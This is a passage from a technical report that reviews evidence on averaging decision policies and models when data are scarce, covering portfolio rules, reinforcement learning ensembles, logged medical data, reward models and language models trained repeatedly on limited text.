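Jorion's rule did badly in combination again. On one dataset with 240-month windows, its risk-adjusted return was 23.15 alone and the equal split's was 4.44, but their combination's was -19.01. Because risk-adjusted return is concave in the amounts invested, combining them with any fixed weight between zero and one would have returned at least 4.44. The negative return must have come from re-estimating the weight every month, since a weight that changes over time can add risk that neither policy has by itself.

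### Averaging minimum-variance portfolios

Average returns are especially hard to estimate, so some investors ignore them and look for the portfolio with the lowest variance. *Diversifying estimation errors* (2021) averages six ways of doing this. One uses the unadjusted sample covariances, four simplify or restrict the estimates, and the last splits the money equally among the assets. The weights in this average can't be negative and are chosen to minimize variance in months left out of the estimation.

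The paper simulates 10,000 sets of returns on 25 assets. The table shows the standard deviation of annual returns (lower is better). The last column covers shrinkage methods, which pull the sample covariances towards a simpler pattern and are in effect well-regularised single policies.

| Months of data | Average of six | Best single member | Best shrinkage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.2% | 18.4% | 16.5% |
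| 120 | 15.7% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| 240 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| 960 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 15.2% |

The figure of 18.4% is probably too high. For minimum-variance portfolios, the variance of an estimated portfolio is exactly the lowest possible variance plus a loss from estimation error. The paper also reports these losses, so we can check the standard deviations against them. The two match closely at every sample size except 60 months, where the losses imply about 16.7% for the best single member. If the losses are right, averaging lowered the standard deviation by 3% instead of 12%. The gain over the best shrinkage method was about 2% and disappeared with more data.

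*Diversifying estimation errors* attributes the gain to nearly uncorrelated errors. The average correlation between two members was 0.17 with 60 months of data and 0.05 with 960. But these are correlations between the sizes of the losses, and the benefit of averaging depends on whether the errors are in the same direction. If two sellers always order too much, by amounts that vary independently, the sizes of their losses are uncorrelated, but averaging their orders still leaves an excess.

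A rough calculation from the losses suggests that if the members' errors had been uncorrelated, the best weights would have lowered the standard deviation at 60 months to about 15.4%, close to the 15.0% of an investor who knew the true covariances. The actual average had a standard deviation of 16.2%. Either the members shared much of their error or error in estimating the weights raised the standard deviation, and probably both.

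Adding members helped in these simulations. With 60 months of data, combining the sample-covariance portfolio with one other member gave a standard deviation of 17.0% on average, and using all six lowered it to 16.2%. Tu and Zhou had warned that combining more than two rules might not help, because there are more weights to estimate. Requiring non-negative weights probably limited the error from estimating the extra weights here.

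The paper also tests the method on daily US returns from 1973 to 2019, using 756 days of data for each estimate. The four datasets contain 6 to 30 portfolios each, so they have plenty of records per asset. The plain average was at most 0.7% less variable than the sample-covariance portfolio, and on one dataset it was slightly more variable. A version that gave more weight to recent months when choosing the averaging weights did about 2% better than the sample-covariance portfolio, so most of that gain came from adapting to change.

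With 500 stocks and the same 756 days, data were scarce relative to the number of assets, and the gain from averaging was much larger. The sample-covariance portfolio had a standard deviation of 11.6%, the best single member 9.0%, and the plain average 8.5%. A shrinkage method did almost as well as the average, at 8.6%, as expected from the solvable models. Averaging the covariance estimates and then calculating a single portfolio did better than either, at 8.3%.

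The averaged portfolio also traded less. With 500 stocks, the version that favored recent months traded about 10% of its wealth per month, compared with 50% for the sample-covariance portfolio and 19% to 33% for the main shrinkage methods. Lower turnover reduces trading costs, which the standard deviation doesn't measure. But three of the shrinkage methods earned more return per unit of risk before those costs.

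### Bagging a single method

The portfolio tests so far combine different methods, but bagging needs only one method. Anderson and Nguyen (2019) tested it in *When can we improve on sample average approximation for stochastic optimization?* They solved each problem on 400 resamples of the data and averaged the solutions.

Their first test had ten cost functions, each with one decision $x$ and one random quantity $y$. They combined each cost function with five distributions of $y$ and drew 1,000 samples of 10, 20 and 50 records. Bagging brought no consistent improvement. The form of the costs helps to explain this. Each cost is

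$$x^2+\alpha x^2y+\beta xy^2+\gamma xy,$$

where α, β and γ are fixed numbers. Let $\bar y$ be the sample mean of $y$ and $\overline{y^2}$ the sample mean of its square. As long as $1+\alpha\bar y$ is positive, sample average approximation without limits on $x$ chooses

$$x=-\frac{\beta\,\overline{y^2}+\gamma\,\bar y}{2(1+\alpha\bar y)}.$$

This decision changes smoothly with two sample means, so it has no abrupt jumps for bagging to smooth.

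Bagging did well in the second test, which used portfolios of five stocks. Anderson and Nguyen recommend routinely considering it for problems with several decision variables, though they say it usually improves only modestly on sample average approximation. A single family of five-stock problems is narrow evidence for such a general recommendation.

When returns have extreme values, Qian and colleagues' method of voting across subsamples is an alternative to bagging, and it doesn't necessarily take more computing than sample average approximation. In their supply-network problem, solving the problem on many small subsamples could be faster than solving it once on all the records, because computing time grows faster than the number of records.

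In Anderson and Nguyen's first test, only a Bayesian method consistently beat sample average approximation. It also uses averaging, but it first averages the possible distributions of $y$ and then makes one decision for the averaged distribution. Distributions that better fit the records and prior beliefs get more weight. However, the method had an advantage over bagging because Anderson and Nguyen gave it the family that the true distribution came from.

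## Reinforcement learning policies trained on few environments

In the inventory and portfolio tests, each decision was largely independent of the others. A *reinforcement learning* agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next, and it learns from the rewards that follow. Such an agent can practise for millions of steps and still be short of data. If it practises finding the exit in only four buildings, it may learn a policy that works in those four and fails in a fifth. The scarce data are the environments, so in this section n is the number of training environments. The usual measure of success is the *return*, the total reward in one episode, and an overfitting policy earns a lower return in unseen environments than in the training ones.

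### One teacher, many students

Training K agents from scratch takes K times as much practice as training one. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that requires less practice, called *policy distillation*. One trained agent, the teacher, acts in the training environments, producing a record of situations and its action in each. Fresh networks, the students, then learn to reproduce those actions. The students differ only in their random seeds, and the ensemble averages their outputs.

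Even a single student sometimes does better than its teacher in unseen environments. One proposed reason is that the student learns from fixed targets, while the teacher's targets shifted as its policy changed.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the ensemble can lose when the test environments are symmetric variants of the training ones, such as rotated copies. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the best policy in the test environments and $J$ that of an ensemble of K students. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

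$$J^*-J\;\le\;\frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\right)}\left(\Delta\,C_1+\frac{C_2(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt K}\right).$$

Here Δ measures how far a test environment can be from the nearest training environment, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on K. The discount factor γ < 1 sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next situation and the policy's action can change when the current situation changes slightly.

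The proof first shows that an infinitely large ensemble reproduces the teacher's actions exactly in the recorded situations, and that in a rotated situation its action is off by at most a constant times Δ. It then shows that an ensemble of K students differs from the infinite one by a random error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. Finally, it shows that small errors in the actions reduce the return only slightly if rewards and movements respond smoothly. The $1/\sqrt K$ term is thus the seed variance, expressed as a standard deviation, and the Δ term is the error that all students share because they learned from the same environments.

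The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, single-number actions and a teacher that is perfect in the training environments. Its smoothness condition, that $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ is below one, is even harder to meet. A robot arm's position carries over from one step to the next, so $L_T$ is at least 1. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, $L_\pi$ must then be about 0.01 or less, so the policy can hardly react to what it observes. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the limit could be too large to mean anything in practice, and they tested whether averaging helps when the assumptions fail.

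### A robot arm and a maze

In the first test, a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow has to move its hand to a target. The environments differ only in where the shoulder sits on a circle around the target. The training positions are evenly spaced, while the test positions can be anywhere on the circle. The teacher is a hand-written policy that is optimal for this task. The table shows average returns over 20 runs, along with Δ, which equals 2 sin(90°/n) for n evenly spaced positions.

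| Training environments | Students | Δ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The task is the same at every position, so a perfect policy would also earn a return of 1.17 in testing. A single student trained on four environments falls 0.39 short. Averaging 100 such students closes about half of this gap, while training one student on eight environments closes 85% of it. The training return is practically the same in every row, so it does not reflect these differences.

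The gains also don't follow the shape of the bound. Going from 10 students to 100 raised the return more than going from 1 to 10 did, although $1/\sqrt K$ falls much less between 10 and 100. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on the loss, but a designer can't use the formula to choose how many students to train. A designer who knew about the symmetry could instead measure every position along and across the line from the shoulder to the target. All the environments would then look identical, so training on one would be enough.

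In a second version of the task, the arm's starting pose varied as well. A student trained on four environments, with one starting pose in each, had a test return of 0.39. Adding 12 more starting poses in the same four environments raised this to 0.49 when the poses were random and to 0.48 when they were chosen to complete the symmetry, so more varied data helped even without new environments. However, the teacher was trained on the full range of environments, including the kind used for testing, and its additional demonstrations may be better than those of a teacher trained on only four.

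The Four Rooms test is closer to ordinary practice. An agent has to walk through doorways to a goal in a grid of four rooms, and the positions of the doorways, goal and starting point vary between layouts. An episode earns 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The teacher learned by trial and error over 8 million steps in 200 training layouts. Its return was 0.92 in those layouts and 0.74 in unseen ones, so it failed in about a quarter of the unseen layouts.

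Weltevrede and colleagues trained students on three sets of 500,000 recorded situations:

- situations from the teacher's ordinary episodes
- situations the teacher met after an exploring policy had first wandered for up to 50 steps
- an equal mixture of ordinary episodes and pure exploration

On all three datasets, an ensemble of ten students matched the teacher's 0.92 in training and did better than a single student in testing. Both of the more varied sets worked better than the ordinary episodes. Ten students trained on the second set did significantly better than the teacher in unseen layouts.

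Collecting that set took about a million steps, which added 12% to the steps the teacher had already used. Training ten students nearly doubled the total computing time, since each student took about 10 minutes and the teacher took about two hours. The paper doesn't compare ten students with one larger student, which is the natural alternative suggested by the results on random features.

### Members that learn from different environments

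Averaging these students can't reduce the error they share from learning in the same environments. Each ensemble member can instead be trained on a different subset of the environments. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats each level of a game as one training example and proposes an ensemble of policies for choosing actions in unseen levels.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) starts from the uncertainty that remains after training on few environments. Many environments are consistent with the agent's experience, and it can't observe which one it is in. The best policy under this uncertainty may be to hedge, even if hedging isn't the best policy in any individual environment.

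Suppose a new building has two doors, only one of which opens, and that it is the left one in 60% of buildings. After a failed attempt, the agent sees exactly what it saw before, and it has no memory. A policy that always tries the left door never gets out of 40% of buildings. A policy that tries the left door with probability 0.6 on each attempt always gets out eventually, after an average of

$$0.6\times\frac1{0.6}+0.4\times\frac1{0.4}=2\text{ attempts}.$$

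Ordinary training doesn't teach the agent to hedge, because in a few familiar buildings it can memorise which door opens.

Ghosh and colleagues train each policy on its own subset of the environments and penalize it for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales these values to add up to one. If two members choose left with probability 0.9 and a third chooses right with probability 0.9, averaging gives left a probability of 0.63, while this rule gives 0.5. The rule therefore gives more weight to a minority's choice, in case the majority is wrong. In their tests on video games with computer-generated levels, this method did better on unseen levels than standard training methods.

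A majority vote removes the hedge. If 60% of the members favor the left door, the agent always goes left and gets stuck in 40% of buildings. Averaging the members' probabilities and then taking the most probable action has the same effect. Weltevrede and colleagues do this in Four Rooms because the optimal policy there is deterministic, but a deterministic policy may not be optimal for an agent that is still uncertain after 200 layouts.

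Voting works well when the main risk is a rare but serious mistake. In *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2002) learned policies from small planning problems and applied them to larger ones, for example from puzzles with five or six blocks to puzzles with 20. Each of the ensemble's nine policies learned from 50 examples drawn from a pool of 200, and the ensemble took the action with the most votes. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

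| Problem | One policy, 50 examples | One policy, 200 examples | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Stacking, two block colors | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Stacking with repainting | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Repainting, harder version | 43% | 42% | 97% |
| Deliveries | 82% | 93% | 96% |
| Deliveries with rain | 76% | 85% | 96% |

The number of steps in successful attempts hardly changed. The vote mostly eliminated mistakes that made an attempt fail, such as endlessly taking a block off a finished tower and putting it back. These mistakes usually came from a faulty rule that a member had learned from a few misleading examples, and most of the other members had not learned the same rule from them.

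In a long task, a small reduction in such mistakes greatly raises the success rate. Successful attempts at the harder repainting problem took about 75 steps. If a fatal mistake is equally likely at every step, a success rate of 43% corresponds to a mistake at 1.1% of steps, and 97% to one at 0.04%. The members' errors were still far from independent. If nine independent members each erred at 1.1% of steps, five would err at once at only about one step in 45 million.

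Voting also can't supply a concept that none of the member policies can express. In the first delivery problem, a single policy solved 99% of the test problems after Yoon and colleagues added some hand-written concepts to its rule language, compared with 96% for the vote.

### When the average action is the wrong one

Averaging actions, like averaging any decisions, can fail when the loss is non-convex, because the mean of several good actions may be a bad one. Suppose a robot has to drive around a wall straight ahead, and three policies recommend steering −35, −31 and +30 degrees. All three actions avoid the wall, but their mean, −12 degrees, may not. *SEERL* (Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues, 2021) points out that one extreme recommendation can also pull the mean away from an otherwise good action.

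*SEERL* uses a kind of vote for such cases. It divides the range of possible actions into five equal bins, finds the bin with the most recommendations and averages only those. If the robot can steer up to 45 degrees either way, −35 and −31 fall into the same bin, and the robot steers −33 degrees. But two nearly identical actions on either side of a boundary count as different, so the result can depend on where the bins begin.

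Leaving out poor members before combining the rest can also help. Saphal and colleagues save several policies during a single training run, raising the learning rate sharply after each one so that the next ends up different. They then select a subset by balancing each policy's errors against how much its actions differ from the others'. They found that an ensemble needed some diversity but performed poorly when its policies were extremely diverse.

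When an agent chooses between separate actions, averaging the policies' probabilities avoids impossible compromises but can make the agent move back and forth. For example, in a corridor with one exit three steps to the left and another three steps to the right, one policy might always go left and the other always right, so each gets out in three steps. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step takes nine steps on average. A vote that always breaks ties in the same direction takes three steps, as does choosing one policy at random at the start and following it to the end.

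Choosing one member at random for each episode keeps that member's plan intact, but the expected performance is only the average of the members' performances. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses this approach to explore during the training of language models, with a randomly chosen member writing each response in full. Members that disagree try different kinds of responses, and all the members can learn from the results.

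### Policies learned from logged data

In medicine, an agent usually can't practise at all and has to learn from records of past treatment. Each record shows the outcome of the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened with another. A standard way to estimate the value of a new policy π from n patient records is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

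where $x_i$ describes patient i, $a_i$ is the treatment given, $r_i$ is the outcome and $p$ is the probability with which doctors chose that treatment for such patients. Dividing by $p$ gives more weight to rare treatments, to make up for how seldom they appear.

This correction makes overfitting easy. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 2% of patients of some type, and one of them recovered. When estimating the outcome of a policy that always prescribes the drug to such patients, that patient's record counts 50 times. With 200 records and a value of 1 for recovery, this one patient adds 0.25 to the estimated average outcome. A method that maximises the estimate will therefore tend to prescribe the drug.

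*Clinical decision making under uncertainty* (2024) uses resampling to estimate how uncertain a policy's estimated value is and to learn better policies. In the example, about 37% of resamples would leave out the influential patient, and the policies trained on them would have no basis for preferring the drug. If all the other policies prescribed it, averaging would lower the probability of prescribing it from 100% to about 63%. Averaging therefore limits the damage from one lucky recovery, but a majority vote would still prescribe the drug every time.

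Resampling can't correct a bias in the records. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked fitter, and the records don't include how fit each patient looked, every resample will exaggerate the drug's benefit.

The Four Rooms test contains a similar failure. Besides distillation, Weltevrede and colleagues tried *behaviour cloning*, in which students are trained only on the actions in the log, not on what the teacher would have done. Ten students trained on the teacher's varied episodes did significantly better than one student trained on its ordinary episodes. But students trained on the log that was half pure exploration did much worse, because they also learned to imitate the exploring policy, which never aims for the goal. With distillation, the same situations were useful because the students learned the teacher's recommended action in each.

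### Learned reward models

Such shared errors can also persist in ensembles of *reward models*. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's responses, and training a policy to maximize the score also favors responses that the reward model overrates. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Members with separate pre-training runs made a better ensemble than members that differed only in their final training, but they still shared errors that the policy could exploit. In the more recent *POETS*, Menet and colleagues made ensembles of this kind need much less computation. A policy trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy implies a reward function, so their ensemble of policies also serves as an ensemble of reward models. Its members share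 most of their weights, and 16 of them take only 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than one. On molecular design tasks, the variance of the members' implied rewards correlated almost perfectly with their squared error. High variance was therefore a good sign of large errors on those tasks, but in any ensemble, variance can't reveal an error that all members share.

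## Language models trained repeatedly on limited text

A language model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In this report's terms, it is a policy whose decision is a forecast and whose loss is the log loss. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Researchers average it over a test text and express it in nats per token. If the loss is 0.1 nats lower, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 10% higher.

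Developers have usually had enough text to train a model on each passage only about once. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that the computing used for this training grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. Several research groups have therefore trained models repeatedly on a fixed amount of text. Single models then overfit, which makes these experiments a large test of whether averaging helps. They are also better controlled than the tests on hospitals and portfolios, because researchers can train as many ensemble members as they like on exactly the same data and measure the loss on millions of held-out tokens.

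The comparison with decision policies has limits. The next token in a test text doesn't depend on the forecast and can be used to score any other forecast, whereas a patient's record shows the result of only one treatment. Two forecasts can always be averaged, which isn't true of two driving routes. When a model writes text, each token it generates becomes part of its input, as in reinforcement learning, but the log loss doesn't measure how the resulting errors build up. Hundreds of millions of tokens are also scarce only relative to models with even more parameters.

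### The gain from averaging under log loss

For log loss, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Let $q_k(y)$ be the probability that member k gives to token $y$. A network first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Averaging the members' logits gives the rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$\bar q(y)=\frac1Z\prod_k q_k(y)^{1/K},\qquad Z=\sum_y\prod_k q_k(y)^{1/K}.$$

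Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\underbrace{-\log\bar q(y)}_{\text{ensemble loss}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\left[-\log q_k(y)\right]}_{\text{mean member loss}}-\underbrace{(-\log Z)}_{\text{gain}}.$$

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and across all tokens, the ordinary means of the members' probabilities add up to one. So Z is at most one, and the gain is never negative. The gain is zero only if all members make the same forecast.

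This is the counterpart of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for squared error. The gain depends only on how much the members disagree, not on which token comes next. With the earlier forecasts of 0.7 and 0.97 for one of two outcomes, Z is 0.919, so the gain is 0.085 nats. If the likely outcome occurs, the members' mean loss is 0.194 and the ensemble's is 0.109. If the unlikely one occurs, the losses are 2.355 and 2.271.

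By Jensen's inequality, averaging the probabilities themselves also never gives a higher loss than the members' average loss, but with this method the gain depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.013 nats for the likely outcome and 0.553 nats for the unlikely one. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the gain from either method the ensemble's *spread*.

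### Members that overfit more than the best single model

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model had seven parameters per token, whereas a common rule when text is plentiful is about 20 tokens per parameter. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the training text raised the loss on held-out text. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

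Stronger regularisation largely fixed this. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and with regularisation this strong the loss fell steadily as models grew. Kim and colleagues also averaged the logits of models that differed only in their random seeds. They estimated how low the loss could go with each approach by fitting a curve to the measured losses and extending it to infinitely large models, infinitely many ensemble members, or both.

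| Method | Measured loss | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, usual weight decay | 3.75 (best size) | None, since larger models get worse |
| Single model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 (300 million parameters) | 3.43 as the model grows |
| Ensemble of those 300-million models | | 3.34 as members are added |
| Ensemble of retuned 300-million models | 3.71 (one member), 3.32 (eight) | 3.27 as members are added |
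| Ensemble of retuned, ever larger models | | 3.17 as both increase |

Retuning meant choosing the settings that gave the best large ensemble instead of the best single model. In nearly all the cases tested, the best members trained for twice as many passes over the data as the best single model, with half its weight decay. This raised the loss of each 300-million-parameter member from 3.57 to 3.71 nats, but it also raised the gain from averaging very many of them from 0.23 to 0.44 nats. The loss that the ensemble approaches as members are added therefore fell by 0.07 nats. Sollich and Krogh had found that overfitting members can make the best ensemble in a linear model, and the same was true of these neural networks.

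Single models, by contrast, need more weight decay when they make more passes over the text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tuned single models at 110 combinations of model size, text size and number of passes. Their fitted rule increases weight decay by about 58% when the number of passes doubles.

Kim and colleagues found that the removable loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, as the variance formula predicts, so an ensemble of K members has a loss of about 3.34 + 0.23/K with the original settings and 3.27 + 0.44/K with the retuned ones. By these estimates, the original settings are better for one or two members, the two are equal at three, and the retuned settings are better for larger ensembles. For eight retuned members, the second formula gives 3.325, close to the measured 3.32.

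The limits are less certain than the measured losses. The curve for single models has three free parameters and was fitted to only four model sizes. Repeating the fit with other seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, and the curve for ensembles hardly changed when the fit used four members instead of eight. But the 3.17 figure comes from a curve fitted to extrapolated limits, and Kim and colleagues did not test its stability. They advise treating all the limits as rough estimates. The main comparison doesn't depend entirely on them, because eight retuned members have a measured loss well below the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model.

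That limit also applies to only one way of regularising. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lowered the loss of single models further by adding a second training task, predicting the next token from text with parts randomly hidden. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved results by using smaller batches and cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass. Such changes might therefore close some of the gap between a single model and an ensemble, unless they help the ensemble's members just as much.

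### How much error the members share

Kim and colleagues estimate from their fits that the loss with unlimited text and computing would be about 1.9 nats, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. If that is right, a retuned member has about 1.8 nats of avoidable loss, and averaging very many such members removes about a quarter of it. With the original settings, averaging removes about a seventh. Weaker regularisation therefore makes the members' errors less alike, but they still share most of the error.

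That common error limited ensembles of 150-million-parameter models, because every member was too small to capture some patterns. Even the loss extrapolated to infinitely many members was worse than 3.43, the limit for one large regularised model.

Adding more kinds of randomness did little to make the ensemble members differ more. Kim and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the text. Varying either one alone gave most of the gain, and varying the order helped slightly more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that varying the order as well as the starting weights increased the spread among members by only about 4%.

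Training the members separately matters. In an early test, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly to lower the loss of their average, and the ensemble's loss was only 0.02 nats lower than a single model's. They cite earlier theory that may explain this. If text contains many clues to the next token, a single network may learn to rely on only some of them. Networks trained separately then learn different clues, and their average can use them all. Joint training does not push a network to learn a clue that another already covers.

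### Putting the ensemble into one model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them. Kim and colleagues used distillation to reduce the compute needed. They had the eight retuned members generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on nine parts generated text to one part real text, with 16 passes through the real text. The new model had a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the same size.

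Much of this improvement did not require an ensemble, however. When a single retuned model with a loss of 3.71 generated the text, a student of the same size reached 3.43. One teacher could therefore provide 0.14 of the 0.21 nats by which the ensemble's student beat the best ordinary 300-million-parameter model. The mixture had to include real text. In a test with one teacher, a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, far worse than the teacher's.

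Kim and colleagues also tested ensembles on mathematics. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model with three billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
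| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and four passes | 35.8% |
| Average of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better than one model trained on all 73 billion. Only 4.8 percentage points of the ensemble's improvement came from averaging. About 5.2 came from better single-model settings, which the model trained on the full collection did not have. The ensemble also took more training, since eight models each making four passes through 4 billion tokens process 128 billion in total.

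The eight networks could also be combined by averaging their parameters into one network, which reached an accuracy of 41.3% and took no more computation to run than a single member. This worked because all eight started from the same trained model. When Kim and colleagues averaged the parameters of models trained from scratch, the resulting model answered questions little better than chance. Two such networks may have learned similar things but stored them in different parameters, so averaging their parameters may not produce sensible predictions, even though averaging their outputs does.

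### Why averaging helps with late overfitting

Kim and colleagues found by experiment that ensemble members should train for longer. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, derived a reason for this in random-feature models, the networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights. All K members train on the same examples, in the same order on every pass, but have different random features. After training time $t$, the ensemble's expected squared error is

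$$\underbrace{C_{\text{cross}}(t)}_{\text{shared}}+\frac1K\underbrace{\left[C_{\text{self}}(t)-C_{\text{cross}}(t)\right]}_{\text{not shared}}.$$

$C_{\text{self}}$ is the mean squared error of one member, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the mean product of two members' errors on the same case. This is the standard variance formula, extended to include bias and to track the errors during training.

Yang and colleagues solved the case where each model has exactly as many parameters as there are training examples and the data contain no noise. Late in training, a single model's error grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, while the error the models share stays bounded. The models' errors therefore become less correlated as they overfit, and averaging reduces the part that grows.

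This changes when training should stop. If every feature matters equally to the right prediction, the late error of a large ensemble is approximately

$$\text{constant}+\frac{c_1\sqrt t}{K}+\frac{c_2}{t},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The middle term is overfitting, and the last is shared error that further training can still remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best time of

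$$t=\left(\frac{2c_2K}{c_1}\right)^{2/3}.$$

An ensemble with eight times as many members should therefore train each one four times as long. Total compute is proportional to $Kt$, the number of members times the training time, so ten times as much compute should go to about 4 times as many members, each trained 2.5 times as long. This cuts the error above the lowest reachable level by 60%. If the right prediction relies more on the strongest features, the best training time grows in proportion to $K$. If it relies more on the weakest, the best training time levels off, and extra compute should go to more members.

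The case Yang and colleagues solved favors ensembles, because it puts the single model at the peak of double descent. Their analysis predicts that error no longer grows without limit when the number of parameters differs from the number of examples. Real text is also noisy, and all the members of an ensemble fit the same noise.

Still, their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. They trained 20 models with 85 million parameters each, for 40 passes through 20 million tokens. The loss that averaging could remove was nearly constant for the first six or seven passes, then grew about tenfold by the last one. With K models in the ensemble, this loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, whether the models read the text in the same order or in different orders. In a related test with 100 million tokens, the best number of passes grew like $K^{0.27}$, so an ensemble of four should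 train about 45% longer than a single model. This exponent is smaller than the 2/3 in the equal-features case.

### Members from one run, with learned weights

Training every member from scratch repeats a lot of work. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many members from each training run instead. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of text. Every two passes through the text, they lowered the learning rate to let the model settle, saved a copy, and raised the rate again to move the model to different weights. Two runs of 128 passes each gave 128 members.

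Members that share most of their training tend to make the same errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this by starting several continuations from one partly trained model. If the members share a fraction $s$ of their training, the proportion of the spread they lose is about

$$0.857\,s^{0.445}.$$

When ensemble members shared the first half of their training, the spread between them fell by 63%. Sharing only the first tenth reduced it by about 31%. After the same shared start, members trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, had only a quarter to a half of the spread of fully retrained members.

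After the first eight cycles, Mandal and colleagues trained each new copy partly to match the forecasts of the one before. This *chain distillation* made successive copies even more similar, but the copies improved by more than enough to compensate, and the ensemble's loss fell from 3.028 to 3.003. Eight independent models, each trained for 32 passes, had a loss of 3.048 when averaged equally.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a loss term that rewards disagreement between members, but it was less useful. It increased the spread at every model size, but the members' own losses rose by nearly as much, so the ensemble barely improved.

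The *q0* method also learns the weights. Mandal and colleagues set aside about 132,000 tokens and recorded the probability each member gave to the correct token. They then chose the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimized the log loss of the averaged probabilities. To use only a few members, they kept those with the largest weights. A simpler rule takes the best individual members and weights them equally. When each method chose eight members, only two were the same. The learned weights favored some individually worse members that made up for the others' errors, and they gave a lower loss than the simpler rule.

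Text that is too scarce for training a model can still be enough for setting ensemble weights. A seller with 20 records could not safely estimate 127 free weights, but here estimating them adds little to the loss. For log loss, estimating K − 1 free weights from n independent cases adds roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats, which is 0.0005 for 128 members and 132,000 tokens. The real increase is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even ten times as much would be small next to the 0.044 nats that separate *q0* from the equal average of independent models.

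### Ensembles at equal compute

Mandal and colleagues report that *q0* matched the eight independent models with a total of about 56 passes instead of 256, or 4.6 times fewer. But each *q0* pass takes more computation, because its model runs ten of its 30 layers five times from the start of training, while the independent models did so only in the second half. Distillation also requires running the previous copy. A rough count of these operations suggests that *q0* used closer to 2.5 times less computation. That is still a substantial saving, though it comes from comparing two kinds of ensemble, not an ensemble with a single model.

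Their tests with a small budget do include single models. Each row of the table uses four passes in total.

| How the four passes were used | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, four passes | 3.365 |
| Two independent models, two passes each | 3.501 |
| Four independent models, one pass each | 3.687 |
| One model, averaging four copies saved in the last pass | 3.326 |

Splitting a small training budget between independent models hurts because each model learns too little, and averaging can't fix that. Averaging copies from the end of a single run did help, and it requires almost no extra training. With larger budgets, a second independent run became worthwhile only at about 128 passes in total, and a third at about 256.

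Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single models on 100 million tokens, allowing up to 40 passes over the data for each model. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, which has four times as many parameters as each member and takes as much compute to train as all four. Across six member sizes, four-member ensembles beat a wider or deeper model by 0.12 to 0.20 nats. However, none of these models used weight decay. Kim and colleagues found that larger models need more weight decay, so the comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage. Stopping training at the best point would have made up for only part of this.

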